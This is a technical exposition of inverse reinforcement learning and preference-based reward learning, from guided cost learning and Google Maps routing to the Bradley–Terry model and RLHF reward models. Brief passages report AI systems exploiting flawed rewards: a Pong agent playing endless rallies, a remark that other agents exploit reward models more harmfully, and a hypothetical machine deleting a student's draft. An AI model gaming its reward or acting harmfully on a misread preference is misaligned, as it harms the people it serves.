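Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the second term from samples. The learner keeps a partly optimised policy *q*, records some of its runs, and weights each run by exp(r(ζ))/q(ζ). If *q* takes the courier's two routes equally often and *w* is 4.39, the weights are in the ratio 80 to 20, which gives the correct averages. On long runs a few samples can receive nearly all the weight, so *q* has to stay close to the policy that the current reward implies. The learner therefore alternates between small improvements to the reward and to *q*, without fully solving the control problem for any one reward. The method needs no formula for the dynamics, and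 the reward can be a neural network. Finn and colleagues used it to teach a robot to place dishes in a rack and to pour from one cup into another.

Adversarial methods alternate in a similar way. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm already has this structure. The trial reward works as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far, and the next policy is one that the classifier misclassifies as the demonstrator. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, the classifier is a neural network that scores how likely each state-action pair is to have come from the demonstrator. Each round of training adjusts the policy slightly towards higher scores, then retrains the classifier.

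If the learner matches the demonstrator exactly, the classifier can no longer tell them apart and gives every state and action a score of one half. The final reward is then constant and can't be used for planning, so only the policy is useful. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2018) keeps a reward by giving the classifier the form exp(*f*)/(exp(*f*) + π), where π is the learner's policy. When the score is one half, *f* equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. Cao and colleagues showed that this reward adds no information beyond the demonstrator's behaviour, so the observer has to restrict *f* further, for example by assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

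*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) includes a method that removes the policy-optimisation step. Its classifier compares the learner's current policy with a second, trainable policy. When the classifier is as accurate as possible, the trainable policy equals the demonstrator's, and the learner adopts it.

Computing action values from a reward requires planning, but computing the reward from action values takes only a subtraction. Bajgar (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore samples action values and computes the reward for each sample. This calculation also gives a gradient, which makes the sampling more efficient.

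Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) use a related idea in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, searching for a cost and a value function together. The two must satisfy Bellman's equation as an inequality for every state and action, and come as close as possible to equality for the actions the demonstrator took. Approximating the value function with polynomials makes this a single convex problem, so the method never has to find the best policy for a trial cost. As the number of recordings and the degree of the polynomials grow, the gap between the estimated policy and the demonstrator's shrinks to zero. They tested the method on three small systems: a linear regulator, a temperature controller and an inverted pendulum. Larger systems would be difficult, because a polynomial of degree 6 has 28 terms in two variables but 8,008 in ten.

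Sensor noise causes a further error that more data does not remove. If a position sensor's errors have a variance of 1, the average of the squared readings is too high by 1, so a cost fitted to them will be wrong. A sequel, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026), corrects such averages before fitting the cost. The method requires the distribution of the noise, which engineers can measure by calibrating the sensor.

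### Taxi routes and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks they collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. Twenty-two features described each route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. To reduce computing time, the learner considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes. Each method predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end points.

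| Method | Average share of the distance matched | Trips at least 90 percent matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Largest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-level formula | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy was significantly better than the others. On the stricter measure, it led the action-level formula by less than 3 percentage points and the fastest-route rule by 10, so learning preferences at all mattered more than choosing between maximum entropy and the action-level formula. The margin method did worse partly because it looks for a reward that makes the recorded routes clearly better than all others, and real drivers are often too inconsistent for such a reward to exist.

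Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same family of methods to a worldwide road network with 200 million states, using anonymised trips from people navigating with the app. Worldwide, the fastest route exactly matched the traveller's route on 38.9 percent of car trips. Adding hand-designed penalties raised this to 42.8 percent, and the learned reward reached 49.6 percent. The gain from 42.8 to 49.6 percent is the 16 percent relative improvement in the study's headline result. The headline's 24 percent improvement was for two-wheelers, for which there was no worldwide data. The app had probably suggested some of the routes people took, so exact matches don't purely reflect travellers' preferences.

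To make the control problem manageable, the developers divided the map into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also introduced Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, an algorithm that assumes travelers make noisily rational choices for the first H steps of a trip and then follow the best route, which an ordinary shortest-path search finds quickly. The algorithm becomes the maximum entropy method when H is unlimited, the Bayesian action-level formula when H = 1, and essentially the margin method when H = 0. Earlier researchers had proposed these rules for different reasons, but they are all settings of one parameter. A higher H takes more computing.

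The setting made little difference to accuracy once it was above zero. Another comparison used a smaller set of cities and the most detailed type of reward, which combined a neural network with a large set of sparse weights. Maximum entropy matched 50.1 percent of car trips, the Bayesian formula 49.9 percent, the new algorithm 50.3 percent and the margin method 46.8 percent. The first three methods each scored about 5 percentage points higher with this reward than with a simple weighted sum of features.

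### Copying the policy instead

Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's policy directly, without inferring a reward. It trains a model on the recorded demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, without needing a model of the dynamics or solving a control problem.

Its main weakness is that small errors can accumulate. A clone that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps has a 63 percent chance of making at least one within 100 steps. A mistake may lead to a state the demonstrator never visited, where the clone has no example to follow and is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the run's length. A learner with a reward and a model of the dynamics can work out how to recover from a state nobody demonstrated. In the pendulum test, Wang and colleagues found that controllers based on a recovered cost handled unfamiliar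 conditions and errors in the dynamics model better than clones did.

A reward also helps when the task changes. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward still applies. Their best-known example is a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used reinforcement learning with that reward to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres. For Google Maps, every destination is in effect a new task. A table of action probabilities for each pair of state and destination would be 200 million times as large as a table for one destination, but the same road rewards work for every destination. The developers can compute those rewards in advance and pass them to a standard route search. This advantage depends on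 recovering the right reward, which the robot that crossed the lawn after the front door closed had not done.

A reward can also let a machine outperform its demonstrator. The courier crosses the lawn on 20 percent of trips, and so does a clone trained to copy the courier. If *w* is really 4.39, each crossing is equivalent to 1.39 wasted minutes, so the clone loses an average of 0.28 minutes per trip. A robot that maximises the inferred reward avoids this loss by always taking the path, whereas a policy that matches the courier's average features only equals the courier. But if the courier had good reasons to cross that the observer could not see, such as ice on the path, always taking the path would make the robot perform worse.

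When the task and the dynamics stay the same and there are plenty of demonstrations, learning a reward may only add work. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove this exactly for rewards built from any family of policies, where each reward is the logarithm of a policy times a constant. Inverse reinforcement learning over those rewards gives the same answer as behavioural cloning over the policies, whatever the dynamics.

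For example, when developers fine-tune a language model on answers written by people, they train it to predict each next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. This is behavioural cloning, and by the theorem it is also inverse reinforcement learning with the log-probability of the text as the reward. That reward adds no information beyond the model's policy. Inferring a reward would help only if developers restricted it to something simpler than the policy, such as a few features of a good answer, or used it on tasks that the written answers do not cover.

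### How quickly the error falls

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also calculate how many demonstrations a learner needs. They compare two ways to fit a reward when the demonstrator is noisily rational. Maximum likelihood picks the reward whose policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The min-max method picks the reward that minimizes the gap between the recorded runs' return and the best achievable return, including the bonus for randomness. For linear rewards, the gradient of this gap is the one derived above with the sign reversed.

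With unlimited data, the min-max method and maximum likelihood choose the same rewards. With a finite number of demonstrations, they are certain to agree only if the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise the recorded returns depend partly on luck, such as whether a demonstrator happened to meet little traffic. The min-max method compares those returns with an average over all possible traffic, while maximum likelihood uses only the demonstrator's actions in each state. The difference averages out over unlimited demonstrations but not over a few. Random dynamics also make maximum likelihood a non-convex problem in general, so a search can stop at a local optimum that isn't the best solution, while the min-max problem stays convex.

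Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the learned weights falls as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrated runs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution over runs is from the demonstrator's, falls at the same rate towards the lowest value that any such reward can achieve. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only as 1/√*n*, so reducing the bound to a tenth took 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10.

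If the courier crosses the lawn on 20 percent of trips and the penalty for a minute is known, the estimate of *w* has a standard error of 0.25 minutes after 100 recorded trips and 0.125 minutes after 400. Quadrupling the number of trips halves the standard error and cuts the squared error to a quarter.

The theorem holds only if every change in the weights changes the behaviour. The courier example with two unknown weights fails this condition, and more trips between the same two buildings would only determine the combination of weights that affects the choice. The learner must also be able to solve the control problem for each reward it tries. If the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the family fits the demonstrator exactly, no method can improve on the 1/*n* rate for the weights. For random dynamics, it is unknown whether any practical algorithm uses the data as efficiently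 as possible. The paper contains no experiments.

Behavioural cloning has a similar guarantee. With deterministic dynamics, its error also falls as *d*/*n* if the logarithm of the policy is a simple function of *d* features. So neither approach always needs fewer demonstrations. Inferring a reward is better when the demonstrator has simple preferences that lead to complicated behaviour, as a driver's do on a large road network. Cloning is better when the behaviour is simple but no reward in the chosen family would produce it. In that case, more demonstrations bring the estimated reward weights closer to the best fit in that family, but the resulting policy still differs from the demonstrator's.

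## Errors in the model of the person being observed

Every inference from behaviour depends on a behavioural model. The courier robot assumed that walkers know both routes and make a noisily rational choice between them, so when it saw one walker take the path, the probability it gave to *w* = 9 rose from 0.5 to 0.89. But if the walker thought the lawn was closed, they would have taken the path whatever *w* was, so the walk provided no evidence about *w* and the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

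More data makes the error worse. After five walkers who all think the lawn is closed, the robot gives odds of about 41,000 to 1 that *w* is 9. If *w* is really 1, the robot will take the path and lose 2 minutes on every trip. A better model, which assumed that half of all walkers don't know about the lawn, would have limited the error. One walker would have raised the probability that *w* is 9 to 0.64, and five would have raised it to 0.95.

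In this example the robot is wrong about which options the walker was choosing between. Skalse and Abate cite *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) as showing that such errors can be catastrophic. People also make systematic mistakes about options they do know. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Most people would say that the student misjudged the work. A machine that assumes the student is impatient might instead infer that the student loves writing through the night, and might then try to help by deleting the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

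### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot learn both a person's biases and their reward from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

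For any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and returns π, the observed person's policy. Without assumptions about the planner, the person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward. A machine in this position can't protect itself by acting cautiously either, because whatever policy it follows, some reward would give that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. But some absurd pairs, such as those in the first three rows of this table, are almost as simple as π because they consist of π and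 a line or two of code.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a robot with this reward should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows π whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything the person would not do |
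| Reversed | The true planner, but it flips the sign of the reward first | The true reward with its sign flipped | The opposite of what the person wants |

The reversed pair fits because the two changes of sign cancel. If −p is the planner that treats any reward R as −R, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The pair is about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs. It describes a walker who wants as much delay and damage as possible but plans as if they wanted the opposite. If *w* is 9, a robot that adopted this reward would cross the lawn on every trip. Observing people under different dynamics can expose a shaped reward but not the reversed pair, which predicts the same behaviour as the true pair under all dynamics.

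Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the first three in the table. They argue informally that an account of someone's biases has to contain details that the policy does not determine. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices people would pay, but a planner and reward must also specify how much of each price is due to bias. Even if this conjecture is false, the reversed pair is still a problem, because a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish it from the true pair.

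### What the argument assumes

The length of a program depends on the programming language. If a language had a single symbol for the true planner and reward, that pair would be the simplest, but designing a language to favour the true pair would require already knowing it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or flipping a sign. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

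Other measures of simplicity do not help much. The indifferent pair still ranks as simple if the measure includes running time as well as length, and so do the greedy pairs if the planner can read the reward's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the reward, fails because each of these three pairs has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures that use one pair in some states and another elsewhere, and it would not exclude the reversed pair.

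The argument also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob, either to win the money or to flatter him by losing. If she wants the money, she calls because she judges from the cards that her chances are good. If she wants to flatter Bob, she calls because she judges from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her action is the same, but anyone who could read her reasoning as a computer program could tell the two motives apart, provided they knew what each variable stood for. That is much harder to know with a brain.

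Asking Alice does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. It is evidence about her reward only if the observer assumes that people usually understand and report their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They concern what people probably want and what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. People constantly make these assumptions about each other, and often agree. The theorem therefore allows learning from behaviour if the observer assumes something about the person.

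### How wrong a model can be

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how accurate such assumptions have to be. They consider a learner that has unlimited data and picks a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its model of the demonstrator were right. They ask which demonstrators could differ from that model without misleading the learner. The looser standard in the table requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

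| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that keep the best policies | Errors that keep the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Noisily rational, valuing actions as if all later choices will be optimal | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Noisily rational, allowing for noise in later choices | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

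The middle row allows large errors. Suppose *w* is 9, but the walker takes the path on only 60 percent of trips. A robot that assumes a β of 1 infers that *w* is 3.4, which is much too low but still above 3, so the robot correctly takes the path. Walkers who think the lawn is closed do not meet the condition, because when *w* is 1 they take the worse route every time.

A wrong β is harmless if the learner is free to rescale the whole reward, because the error then changes only the reward's scale. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the scaling factor, which is the demonstrator's true β divided by the assumed one. Suppose the walker's β is 0.5, the robot assumes 1, and *w* is 9. If the robot has fixed the penalty for a minute at 1, it infers a *w* of 6. That still leads to the right choice between these two buildings, but on a route where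 the path takes 10 minutes, the robot would cross the lawn, which for the walker is equivalent to 11 minutes. The paper also bounds the harm from a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal. If a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour.

The standard models are much less robust to errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that any such error can change which policies are best, but they presumed that a small error would do little harm. In 2024, they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for opposite rewards. However small the error in the discount factor or dynamics, the distance between the inferred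 and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, the point at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

Potential shaping shows how a small error in the discount factor can have a large effect. If two rewards differ by shaping with a potential of 1,000 in one state, a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.98 behaves identically under both, so the learner infers the same reward whichever is the true one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping no longer cancels, and each visit to that state is worth 10 more under one reward than under the other, so the inferred reward cannot be close to both. With a larger potential, a smaller error would produce the same discrepancy.

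These are worst cases, and an observer who can rule out such extreme rewards may do better. Another worst case arises when the demonstrator has almost no preference, because even a tiny change in their choices can then reverse the inferred reward. A walker who takes the path 50.1 percent of the time appears to want the opposite of one who takes it 49.9 percent of the time. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding rewards this close to zero.

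Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they show that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the behavioural model, so any improvement in the model lowers the limit on the error in the reward. They checked their theory on control tasks with both simulated and human data.

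### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a demonstrator's planner instead of assuming one. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on random grids of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven of the squares. Some demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead. Others misjudged how reliably their moves would work, or gave up a larger reward for a smaller one nearby. Half of the 12 also chose their moves partly at random.

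The learner had 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them, used those to train the planner, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In another, it was given no rewards. It started with a planner that imitated a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table gives the true reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred reward.

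| Method | Average over all 12 | Perfectly rational demonstrator | Unbiased but noisy demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network trained with some known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that starts from perfect rationality, then adapts | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect rationality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

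Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support that conclusion for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation scored at least 96 percent for four of the five kinds of biased demonstrator despite its wrong assumption. But it did badly with most of the noisy demonstrators, and its average was lower than either learned planner's.

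The experiment also showed how much a normative assumption can contribute. When the adaptive network did not start from perfect rationality, its average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 percent. The learner then had no reason to assume a competent demonstrator rather than one who badly pursues the opposite goal, so it could not tell which rewards were good. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) makes the other kind of assumption, that the rewards behind some examples are known, and trains a model to predict rewards directly from imperfect behaviour. Both methods carry over to new tasks only if people have the same biases there. Shah and colleagues point out that this is a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

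### When irrational behaviour is more informative

A bias that the observer understands can make the reward easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias or noise by changing parts of Bellman's equation. For example, lowering the discount factor produced short-sighted people, and distorting the transition probabilities produced optimists. The simulated people acted in 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 possible rewards. A Bayesian observer who knew their exact bias tried to identify the reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

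For every kind of irrationality except one modelled on loss aversion, there was some setting at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person, because a rational person may act identically under many rewards. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they valued speed enough, so their behaviour gave evidence of how much they valued it. The observer started with four equally likely rewards, giving the true one a probability of 25 percent. This typically rose to 50 percent after the observer watched a driver who planned three steps ahead, but hardly changed after it watched one who planned seven.

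The benefit disappears if the observer uses the wrong model of the person. When the observer treated biased people as noisily rational, the results could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a small nearby reward because a larger one was too far away to notice, and the observer wrongly concluded that the two rewards were nearly equal. An approximate model often did much better. An observer that knew the person was short-sighted still learned more than one that assumed noisy rationality, even if it assumed the wrong planning horizon or the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

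Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. Studies of real people therefore provide less direct evidence. Skalse and Abate cite one that found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard models. Those differences confirm that the models are wrong, but they don't show how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones.

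### Using more kinds of evidence

Other measurements, such as response times, can help separate what people want from what they notice or believe. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) cites research showing that response times make estimates of decision models more reliable. A walker who hesitates at the edge of the lawn has probably considered crossing it, while one who walks past without pausing may not know that it is open. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in attention from behaviour, instead of assuming that people plan with an accurate picture of their surroundings. Rawat and Rust describe a related approach from economics, which models people as incurring a penalty for getting information about their situation, and estimates that penalty together with the reward.

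A robot can also ask for more informative demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first demonstrate a task in their own way, then repeat it while attending to particular features. The robot uses a separate β for each feature and each set of demonstrations, with a high β for the features it asked people to consider. If someone ignored the lawn the first time, the robot can allow for inattention instead of concluding that they don't care about the lawn. The method still requires an assumption about how well people follow the instruction, and the experimenters tuned β on simulated feedback.

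### Combining imperfect demonstrators

An observer may not need a detailed model of a demonstrator's mistakes if it knows roughly how large they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator an error limit ε. A reward is feasible for a demonstrator if their return under that reward is within ε of the best possible. The observer keeps only the rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator.

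Suppose one courier always takes the 5-minute path and loses at most a minute per trip by doing so. Then *w* is at least 2. On another route, the path takes 8 minutes and crossing the lawn takes 2, and a second courier always crosses the lawn. If this courier also loses at most a minute per trip, *w* is at most 7. These bounds hold even if neither courier is optimal, and the observer doesn't need to know why they make mistakes.

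The limits are themselves a normative assumption. They can exclude the reversed reward, because a competent person's behaviour would be very poor under it. They still allow a reward of zero everywhere, so Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators outperform by the widest margin a baseline policy known to be worse, such as acting at random.

If the limits are correct, adding demonstrators provably never enlarges the feasible set. The set can also approach the right one even if no demonstrator is near-optimal, as long as their mistakes differ enough that each seriously wrong reward breaks at least one demonstrator's limit. One test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the learned reward, the truly best policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy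 method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewards whatever most demonstrators do, including their shared mistakes.

They found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned to call five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew only one. The learned scores were higher for a correct answer than for one with at most one error 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, worse than guessing.

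The method depends on correct error limits. If *w* is 1, a walker who doesn't know about the lawn loses 2 minutes per trip, so a limit of 1 minute would exclude the true reward. A very loose limit keeps the true reward but excludes few others. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on other data, but they have no principled way to choose the limits.

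### Whether there is a single reward to find

All these methods assume that a person has one reward, however badly they pursue it. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) disputes this, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's argument that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so it has to rank outcomes that the person may not rank. The lawn's owners might care about both the grass and prompt deliveries but have no rate of exchange between the two, in which case there is no true *w*.

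People's judgements can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An observer could still fit a reward to these people, but the result would depend partly on when and how the observer asked.

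One response to conflicting values is to keep a separate reward for each value and discard only the options that some alternative beats on every value. Spizzirri agrees that this represents the conflict better, but argues that it only postpones it, because the machine still has to act. It must apply a weighting that nobody has justified, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical when there are many decisions.

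However, many decisions do not require an exact exchange rate. The courier robot only needs to know whether *w* is above or below 3. If every weighting the owners would accept puts *w* between 4 and 20, the robot can take the path without asking. If the acceptable range runs from 1 to 9, it should ask, and the owners then have to make a decision they would also have faced without a robot. Spizzirri mainly criticizes specifications that can no longer change, but the owners could revise this range at any time. They might still disagree with one another about it, and no amount of watching them would settle whose view the robot should follow.

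## Learning a reward from comparisons

The lawn's owners may never have carried a parcel, so the robot has no trips of theirs to learn from. But they can watch recordings of two trips and say which they prefer. Their answers are also evidence about a hidden reward, and the owners need no skill at the task to give them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a robot needs a behavioural model of answers instead of actions. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two runs, then

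P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the noisily rational formula for two options, with β absorbed into the reward. The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B), much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The learner looks for the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss

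L = −Σ log P(preferred run over rejected run)

The loss is a sum with one term for each answer. The term is almost zero if the model gave that answer a probability near 1, and it grows large as the probability falls toward 0.

Suppose the penalty for a minute is fixed at 1, and 90 percent of the owners' answers favour a trip by the path over a trip across the lawn. The path trip has a reward of −5 and the lawn trip −(2 + *w*), so the difference is *w* − 3. If the model gives the path probability *p*, the average loss is −0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.9. The log odds, *w* − 3, then equal ln 9, so *w* is about 5.2. The average loss is 0.33 at this value, compared with 0.69 at *w* = 3 and 0.60 at *w* = 9. With 100 answers, the estimate of *w* has a standard error of about a third of a minute.

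When the reward is a neural network, gradient descent lowers the same loss. Unlike most inverse reinforcement learning, fitting the reward this way doesn't require the learner to know the dynamics or solve a control problem, because the recordings already show what happened.

### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the method could train neural networks on fairly complex tasks. Their system ran three processes at once: an agent acted to maximise the current estimated reward, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward network kept updating to fit all the answers so far. People could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them.

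Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers computed from the true reward, it did slightly better than the agent trained on that reward directly. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

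Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. On Pong and BeamRider, an agent trained on 3,300 computer-generated answers did nearly as well as one trained on the true score, but on Breakout and Space Invaders it never matched that agent. In Q\*bert, an agent trained on human answers could not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than the true score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

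The people spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task, and they judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did. The experimenters estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

They also trained behaviours for which nobody had a reward. After 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time.

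People sometimes press the wrong button even when the right answer is obvious, so the model included a 10 percent chance that any answer was random. In the courier example, this correction would raise the estimate of *w* from 5.2 to 5.8, because some of the answers for the lawn would count as slips. Three reward networks were each trained on a different sample of the answers, and people compared the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. On some tasks, choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

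The experimenters also tried collecting all the answers at the start of training. The reward network then had no data from the situations that a better agent would reach, and the agent sometimes learned strange behaviour. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Other agents exploit errors in a reward model in more harmful ways.

### What comparisons can reveal

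Comparisons extend reward learning to tasks that people can judge but not perform. For example, people can recognise a backflip by a one-legged robot, even though they can't demonstrate one with the robot's body.

Comparisons can also distinguish between rewards that demonstrations cannot. In the earlier example with two doors, no record of the courier's choices could distinguish the true reward from an alternative that gave +2 for crossing the lawn and −10 for going in by the back door. Suppose the owners instead compare two recordings that stop at the door. Under the true reward, the path trip totals −5 and the lawn trip −8, so 95 percent of answers should favour the path. Under the alternative, the totals are −5 and +2, so 99.9 percent should favour the lawn.

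This works only if people judge only what a clip shows, as the formula assumes. Owners with the rival reward might know that the robot is about to go in by the back door and count that against the lawn trip. Their answers would then match those of owners with the true reward, and the ambiguity would return.

A robot can also ask about choices that a demonstrator never faces. A reward of +0.42 per minute and −0.14 per crossing fitted the courier's record, which implied that the courier prefers longer walks. Under that reward, the courier would choose a 7-minute walk over a 5-minute one 70 percent of the time, so a few dozen answers to that question would probably rule out that reward.

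Comparisons do not fully determine the reward. Comparing clips of equal length cannot identify a constant added to the reward at every step, and people's answers, like their actions, cannot rule out the same reward with its sign reversed.

People could give scores instead of comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores. Even when a computer supplied exact reward totals, a network that learned from comparisons did much better on the robotics tasks than one that learned to predict the totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

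### Reward models for language models

Few people could write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models took up the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. To build a reward model, the developers take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit that number to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. A second language model then learns by reinforcement to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. This can take surprisingly little human feedback. According to Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 30,000 judgements.

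Many developers now use generative reward models, which write out their reasoning about an answer before they score it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, cites evidence that these generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models. NVIDIA trained one on human judgements in which people had scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and had also rated the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is). The reward model earns

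−10 × (1 if the format is wrong) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in pair rating|

For example, if the reward model predicts scores of 4 and 2 for two answers and a pair rating of 2, and people gave 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −2. Because people rate how much better one answer is, the model doesn't have to infer the size of a preference from how often they disagree. But this approach relies on people using the scale consistently.

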